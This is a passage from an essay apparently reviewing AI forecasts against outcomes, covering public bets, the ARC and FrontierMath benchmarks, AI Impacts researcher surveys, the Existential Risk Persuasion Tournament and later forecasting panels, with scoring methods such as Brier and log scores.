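Optimists overestimated the pace of progress. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows that 85 people together gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023, but none did. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reports the higher score for Imagen 3, with only the picture with the raven rejected. So three careful attempts to apply the same written rule gave different counts, and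 the dispute ended only when a model got everything right.

Both sides also had doubts about what the result meant. Vitor had realised soon after making the bet that counting the best of ten pictures made the task too easy. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but disputed the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander published a harder prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key, that GPT-4o failed. Less than a year later, Willison (2026) posted a picture by a newer OpenAI model in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. One picture is weak evidence, but it suggests that image models can now handle more complex prompts than they could in 2025.

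### Litt's number theory papers

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet $750 against Besiroglu's $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Litt would judge the quality himself.

Litt conceded in August 2026, after about 17 months, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. No AI had yet met the terms, but OpenAI had just announced that its model Astra had solved several long-standing problems, and he expected to lose very soon. His stake implied that he gave AI at most a 25% chance, so losing doesn't show that he was badly calibrated. He says he wrongly assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the best work so far covers "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He also found that models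 could make up for lacking some human skills by being far better than people at other things.

### Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. In early 2025, forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

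Judges whom both men accept will decide whether a task is technically feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built a product for it. Ten separate specialised systems would not count.

The two later specified that the biographies and obituaries must match those in the New York Times. After Litt raised concerns about the mathematics task, they also limited it to 20 papers whose proofs rely on results already in formal libraries or close to them, and required success on all 20.

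Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on 2 September that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The standings below are as of December 2026 and are provisional, because the judges have no reason to rule before the deadline.

| Task | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Leading models still make most of their simple mistakes on visual questions | Open |
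| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Models can take in a whole novel at once; reliability is the harder part | Probably feasible |
| Write New York Times-quality obituaries without invented facts | The prose is good enough to be plausible, but models still invent things | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | One model solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but only in one setup | Feasible for small games, open for "almost any" |
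| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Same difficulty as with obituaries | Open |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Models write programs this long, but "bug-free" is a very strict standard | Open |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book almost unaided | No AI-written book has that standing | Not met |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay almost unaided | No AI-written screenplay has that standing | Not met |
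| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery almost unaided | AI has solved famous mathematical problems, with varying human help | Disputed |
| Turn written proofs into computer-checkable form | AI produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Probably feasible, though the 20-paper test is a separate matter |

"Approximately zero" looks too low for December, because the standard is feasibility. Much of the evidence on mathematics came after Marcus wrote. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, came six days later. The Riemann proof came in November. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code that people had ever written.

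Marcus is still in a strong position, because Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two tasks. If it fails at the book and the screenplay, it has to succeed at all the others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. The judges would then have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help is too much. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that the Riemann proof needed extensive guidance from a brilliant mathematician, which would rule it out.

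### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow, or to continue a pattern behind an obstacle. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every square correct. Solving the puzzles takes no language and almost no knowledge beyond simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

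Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles helps little. Chollet designed them this way because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not how many skills it already has. He thought language models did badly by this measure. In 2024, when he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize of more than a million dollars for progress on ARC, he argued that they mostly recombine patterns from their training data. Larger models would have more patterns, he said, but would be no better at handling something new. He also thought the focus on language models had delayed general AI by five to ten years. He recommended combining neural networks with a search for short programs that carry out each puzzle's rule.

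For about five years the scores supported Chollet. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o, the product of a far larger effort, solved about 5% in 2024. The best scores from specialised entries rose from about 20% to 34% over the same period, and to just over 50% in the 2024 competition. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but not general intelligence, because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

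A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, all with programs that run offline.

The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the change as one from "passive fluid intelligence" to adapting on the fly. Scores on this version depend heavily on how a model keeps track of what it has tried:

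- In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed its model's poor results on the official test program. OpenAI's own setup let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long.
- In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard program, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.
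- The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system, according to the news site EconoTimes (October 2026).

Chollet dismissed a particular method, and his claim, read narrowly, was largely right. Making language models bigger improved their ARC scores very little, and the scores jumped when developers trained the models to reason at length. Some later successes look even more like his own proposal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Several copies of a model each write and test programs for a puzzle's rule, and another step then inspects and revises the results. But the model that writes the programs is an openly available language model. The view that such models were a detour has therefore held up much worse than the view that size alone would not be enough.

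### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a computer can check and a model is very unlikely to guess. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the problems, said he thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". He seems to have meant the harder ones.

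At the time, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. In December o3 raised this to about 24%, according to Epoch AI, but that figure came from OpenAI. It soon caused an argument because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which many contributors had not known. In 2025 Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10%.

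By the end of 2025 the top score was 40.7%, almost exactly what the median participant in a forecasting survey had expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it reached 94% by September 2026. In July 2025 Epoch AI had added a fourth tier of research-level problems, on which the best model then scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

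Tao's forecast of "several years at least" looked sound for about a year, since most of the problems were still unsolved at the end of 2025. But it took only 22 months to reach 94%, so the forecast was wrong, though he had hedged it with "I think".

### What a beaten test means

A machine that passes a test like these may have acquired the ability the test was meant to measure, or the test may have measured something narrower, as happened with the Winograd schemas. The best way to tell is to see how the machine does on related tasks that nobody designed it to pass.

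For FrontierMath, this evidence strongly favours real ability. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Instead, AI solved hundreds of open research problems, which had no answers to leak, in the same year that it mastered the benchmark. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

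Mathematics is unusual, however, because a computer can check the work. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, which was astonishing but did not carry over to much else. The comparison goes too far, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems also write code and prose. But his point about checking is a good reason not to assume equal progress in law or medicine. Epoch AI similarly warns that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, are much tidier than real research with millions of lines of code.

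Caplan's exam better supports the narrower explanation. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what a particular author had argued, but only 3 and 4 out of 10 on two that required it to apply economic reasoning to a new case. It earned an A by the standard Caplan applied to students, partly because it knew the assigned readings.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra's score on the same set of games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% without any improvement in the model itself. The lower score largely reflected how the test program handled the model's memory, so it would have been poor evidence that the model could not adapt to new situations. The organisers can reasonably reply that a general intelligence should not need special arrangements, but in that case the two scores measure different things.

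Most of these bets defined success without specifying what it would show about AI. Marcus and Brundage, however, agreed beforehand that completing eight of their ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. If Brundage wins, Marcus will find it hard to argue that the tasks measured less than he thought.

| Bet or test | Stated or implied lifetime | Actual lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Levy: no program beats him in a match (1968) | At least 10 years | 21 years |
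| Levy: no electronic world champion (1973) | Indefinite | 24 years |
| Caplan: no A's on five of six midterms (2023) | At least 6 years | First A after 3 months; bet still open |
| Vitor: no correct pictures for three of five scenes (2022) | At least 3 years | 2½ to 3 years, depending on the scorer |
| Litt: no *Annals*-level papers by AI alone (2025) | Nearly 5 years | Conceded after 17 months |
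| Marcus: fewer than eight of ten tasks (2024) | At least 3 years | Still open after 23 months |
| ARC, first version (2019) | None stated | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | None stated | At most 21 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | None stated | About 6 months with OpenAI's adapter; 62.7% with the standard program |
| FrontierMath, original problems (2024) | "Several years at least" | 22 months to reach 94% |
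| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (2025) | None stated | 14 months to reach 97.6% |

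## Surveys of AI researchers

Bets cover only the claims people feel surest about. Surveys give a broader view because their organisers write the questions in advance and put them to hundreds of researchers, most of whom have never made a public forecast. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, leads the best-known series. Her team has used almost the same questions since 2016, so readers can check many of the answers against later events.

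### Who answered, and what they forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round of the survey. It went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016. They estimated dates for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also answered questions about the consequences of advanced AI, including the chance of human extinction.

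The second round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), received replies from 738 of about 4,271 researchers (17%). For the third, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues widened the survey in October 2023 from two conferences to six conferences and journals. They added seven tasks, offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and received 2,778 replies (15%). Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

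Each forecast comes from fewer people than these totals suggest, because every respondent saw only a few of the milestones. In 2016, between 24 and 52 people considered each milestone, and 31 considered the one about theorems. All of them were AI researchers rather than mathematicians. In 2023, each task received about 250 estimates.

Respondents forecast when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, not when someone would actually do it. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Other writers use the median of the 50% answers, which can give a different date. For publishable theorems in the 2016 survey, the averaged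 curve gives 2059 and the median 2066.

### The scores in 2023

In June 2023, Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median dates from the first two survey rounds with the years in which machines first met the milestones. For the 2016 survey, he counted six milestones that came early and six that came late, and he called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The medians were exactly right for playing poker well enough to win the World Series (2019) and writing a good high-school history essay (2023). By the dates in his table, seven milestones came late, or eight if half a year counts, but the balance is still fairly even.

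An earlier check had reached a similar conclusion. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that the respondents had expected about nine milestones by February 2023, and judged that machines had met ten. It also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected everything in two-thirds of the time, 0.29.

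The respondents predicted the overall pace of progress well, but not the details. A forecaster who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, which also adds up to nine successes, would have scored about 0.22, so the respondents' views about which tasks were easier barely improved their score. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander found nine milestones that had come earlier than their median date and none that had come later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. Machines had already reached some of these milestones before the survey, because Grace had kept the old list intact. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the 2022 median for that milestone was 2027. Machines had also learned to group unfamiliar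 objects and write simple sorting programs by 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed, and the judges whom Alexander cites credited it with meeting five of the milestones: sorting long lists, answering three kinds of factual question, and explaining moves in a computer game. The median forecasts for these had ranged from four to ten years. Respondents may have assumed that a question about a task AI had already done must mean something harder, but that does not explain their forecasts for these five, which ChatGPT met only after the survey.

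The score of nine to nil is still too harsh. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by June 2023 no milestone could yet have missed its forecast date. Seven of the nine also trace back to one development, since they involve writing, coding or answering questions, which language models learned to do together. However, Alexander's second table leaves out two milestones, transcribing speech and making video from a new angle, that his first table counts as already met. Including them would have made the score eleven to nil.

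Judges also disagree about what counts as meeting a milestone. The Rethink Priorities post scored the essay milestone as unmet in February 2023 because its author could find no public report of a ChatGPT essay that had earned high marks. A commenter then asked a history teacher to mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the Industrial Revolution. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high mark. Alexander counted the milestone as met that June, after the release of GPT-4.

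### The list in December 2026

The largest errors since then have been in mathematics. One milestone was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates. The median forecast was 2051 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 one. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90. Solutions had been online for almost a year, so some may have been in the training data. But models have since solved much harder unpublished problems in FrontierMath, so machines almost certainly meet this milestone now.

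The median date for theorem proving moved from 2066 to 2037. The full wording requires a machine to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". AI met the first part in 2026, when it solved hundreds of open research problems and several famous ones. Whether it has met the second part is less clear, because people had posed the famous conjectures. Mathematicians also guided some of the work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even so, both median dates now look far too late.

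The 2023 survey is the most striking case, because its respondents had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. They put publishable theorems 22 years away and the solution of a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. Less than three years later, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in September 2026. Having more respondents did not help, because a large sample doesn't average out a mistake that most people in the field share. When Grace's team asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, respondents named computer and mathematical jobs most often.

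The tasks that looked easy in 2016 have often taken longer. The table shows nine of the 32 milestones, with Alexander's median dates.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | Met by 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2066 | 2037 | Proving met; choosing unclear |
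| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Met by about 2024 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Play a random new computer game at novice level within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Arguably met for small puzzle games; open for others |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | 2020 | 2025 | Apparently overdue |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Apparently overdue |
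| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Apparently overdue by the first date |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | 2024 | 2032 | Apparently overdue by the first date |

Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, had the second-shortest forecast in 2016 and the shortest in 2022. Alexander joked that superintelligent machines might still lose at it. Companies have shown robots folding clothes since 2024, but the laundry milestone also requires them to fold as fast as a shop employee.

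"Overdue" here means that no clear public success is known, though the task may be feasible. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, though it received structured data about the game rather than plain video. The leading laboratories then moved on to other work. Perhaps one of them could have beaten the best players at StarCraft or Angry Birds within a year if it had tried, in which case the 2016 respondents were right. The definition of "feasible" was meant to separate what is possible from what companies choose to do, but it makes some forecasts very hard to settle.

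### How the wording changed the answers

To get forecasts of human-level AI, Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, but in every round it was later by more than 60 years.

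| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job likely to be among the last automated. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the effect of asking about specific jobs first as massive. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. But if a few minutes of thinking about jobs can move a forecast by 77 years, the respondents did not have a settled view.

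The format of the question also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half estimated the chance that it would arrive by a fixed year. The two formats should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 respondents put human-level AI 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight to get the published date of 2047.

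The 2016 forecasts also varied by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had taken it in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference, though one would expect them to matter more than place of study if knowledge of the field were driving the forecasts.

### Five years away, whenever you ask

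Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, rather than estimating a date. He compares this to Platt's law, the observation that people tend to predict human-level AI about 30 years ahead, whenever they make the forecast. A respondent who says "six years" to mean "hard, but people are working on it" would give the same answer in 2016 and in 2022. If machines master the task in 2023, the 2016 answer will be off by only one year, but the 2022 answer will be off by five.

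The two sets of medians fit this suspicion. In the 2016 survey, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years. In the 2022 survey, 16 were exactly five years and another six were exactly ten. Such round numbers suggest that the forecasts were rough impressions. Tasks that had seemed close in 2016 seemed about as close in 2022. The median for laundry went from five and a half years to five, and the median for beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice stayed at five.

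The pattern holds only partly. Every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys if respondents had always given the same distance, and none would have moved if they had stuck to their dates. The typical date moved three years later. A few moved much earlier, above all those for the theorems, by 29 years, and the Putnam competition, by 24. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare 18 tasks with the 2016 results and find that 15 dates had moved later and only three earlier, although AI had improved enormously in between.

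Moving a forecast to a later date can be reasonable. Someone who expected a breakthrough within five years and did not see one should move the date back.

By contrast, the forecast for all tasks stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang, Michael Horowitz and colleagues, describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also produced a forecast of 2060, using a slightly looser definition of human-level AI. The date in Grace's surveys then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT. Researchers had published evidence of rapid progress well before then, so much of this shift probably came from seeing a widely discussed product.

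### Late medians and confident dismissals

Grace's team fixed the survey questions before anyone knew the answers, so the results include little-remembered forecasts that a collection of famous quotations would leave out. For example, researchers in 2016 gave almost exactly the right date for poker and were too optimistic about automated phone banking. Across the full list of questions, the 2016 respondents showed no clear bias towards pessimism in the first seven years. Respondents in later rounds were too pessimistic about language and mathematics, but much of that may reflect one large surprise that affected many questions.

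Who replies to a survey can still skew its results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented. They may instead be underrepresented, because in 2023 people working in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and some of them had probably seen models that the public had not.

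A late median date is also different from a dismissal. In 2016, respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AI proving publishable theorems was 2066, but their median date for a 10% chance was 2026. They thought what AI did in mathematics in 2026 was unlikely, but had not ruled it out. The Putnam forecast is a clearer failure, because the corresponding 10% date was 2031 and machines reached the milestone about six years earlier. For human-level AI, the 2016 respondents as a group gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance only by 2061. Quoting only the second date makes them sound much more certain than they were.

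A few respondents to the 2023 survey dismissed AI outright, answering "never" or "infinity" when Grace's team asked for a number of years. The team entered these answers as 100 million years and averaged them with the rest.

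## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The researchers in Grace's surveys earned nothing for being right. A forecasting tournament asks for explicit probabilities, rewards accuracy, and publishes scores when the answers come in. The reward helps only if honesty is the best strategy, and the Brier score makes it so. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected penalty is

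*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Overstating one's confidence costs points on average, and so does retreating towards 50% to look cautious.

Tournaments also include superforecasters, who are chosen for their measured accuracy, whatever their profession. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave this name to the top 2% of entrants in an earlier tournament on world politics, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. Superforecasters' skill at short-range political questions may or may not carry over to AI.

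### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its largest test of this from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote a post on the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, probably by mistake.

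Participants first made forecasts alone and were encouraged to write down their reasons. They then joined teams, discussed their differences, and set out the strongest case for the team's median and for higher and lower figures. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, over four months, neither superforecasters nor specialists materially changed the other side's views.

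*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, scored the forecasts. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Some were about three benchmarks: MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

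| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result is the easiest to interpret because the answer is yes or no. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, which met the gold standard. A benchmark score can take many values, so the probability assigned to the actual outcome depends partly on the cutoff the scorer chooses.

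A forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

One large miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because low probabilities score slightly better whenever the event doesn't happen. If one forecaster gives an event a 2.3% chance and another gives it 10%, the first forecaster's squared error is lower by about 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and higher by about 0.145 if it does. About fifteen non-events offset one miss, so 2.3% is the better forecast only if fewer than about 6% of such events happen.

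Another standard rule, the logarithmic score, penalizes extreme confidence more heavily. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what happened. It is 0.69 for the person who said 50%, 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters. A flat "never" sets *p* to zero, so the penalty is infinite.

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about one in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about one in 500. But the questions were not independent, because better language models contributed to all four results.

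Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology, as well as their knowledge of AI.

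Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the third percentile.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Part of the reason is that many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, but "no change" would have been a very inaccurate forecast for the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relation between participants'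 short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

The next questions resolve in 2030 and will be a stricter test of the two groups. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A less formal group did better on a similar task. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited readers to forecast how AI would develop during 2025, and 421 people replied, most of whom it found through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Some 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

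Forecasters predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of the year. Among these, RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 is the level human experts reached. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in Python programs, Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document.

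| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two of the median forecasts were almost exactly right. However, the RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, and an untested model might have scored higher. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. The OSWorld forecast looked closer when Epoch AI first wrote up the results, but a later correction raised the year's best score from 66.3% to 72.6%, leaving the median almost 13 points too low.

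Cybench was the clear miss, with a forecast 20 points too low. Based on a few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suspects two causes. Some people reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model good at these tasks might also be good at cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, people knew that companies worked hard to raise their scores and expected the remaining progress to be fast. But by the end of the year, all the models Epoch AI had run could together solve only 87% of the problems.

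These forecasters may have come closer than those of 2022 because they were looking one year ahead, whereas the Olympiad result came almost three years after the tournament closed. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an analysis showing that forecasts on Metaculus become less accurate as the time span grows. Another possible reason is that the tournament stopped taking forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

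The 2025 group also had clearer trends to follow. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and made an even larger jump on FrontierMath. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes the best records on AI capabilities to people who took graphs of such trends seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. But a visible jump doesn't always lead to accurate forecasts. In June 2022, just as the tournament began, Google's model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to about 50%, and the superforecasters still thought the scores that models later reached were very unlikely.

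The people were also different. Half of the AI Digest group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than Grace's respondents did. But group members who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, and if anything slightly less. Following the field closely may therefore have mattered more than optimism, even in a year of fast progress.

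The group was less accurate on questions with no clear trend to extrapolate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Their record on questions about dangerous capabilities was mixed. Nardo sees a similar pattern in other well-known forecasts, where the technical predictions have been much more accurate than the political and cultural ones.

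Another reason not to rank this group too far above the tournament is that the two were tested differently. Epoch AI compared median forecasts with results, and a median can be right even if the forecasters were much too sure or much too unsure. The tournament scored probabilities, which is a harder test.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and others, describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public also answer the questions. Asking monthly lets the institute see who changes their mind and when.

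These experts are not dismissive of AI. Their median forecasts for 2030 had AI using 7% of American electricity, about seven times the 2025 level, and assisting in 18% of working hours, about four times the 2025 level. But their forecasts of capabilities have tended to be too low where early results are available.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

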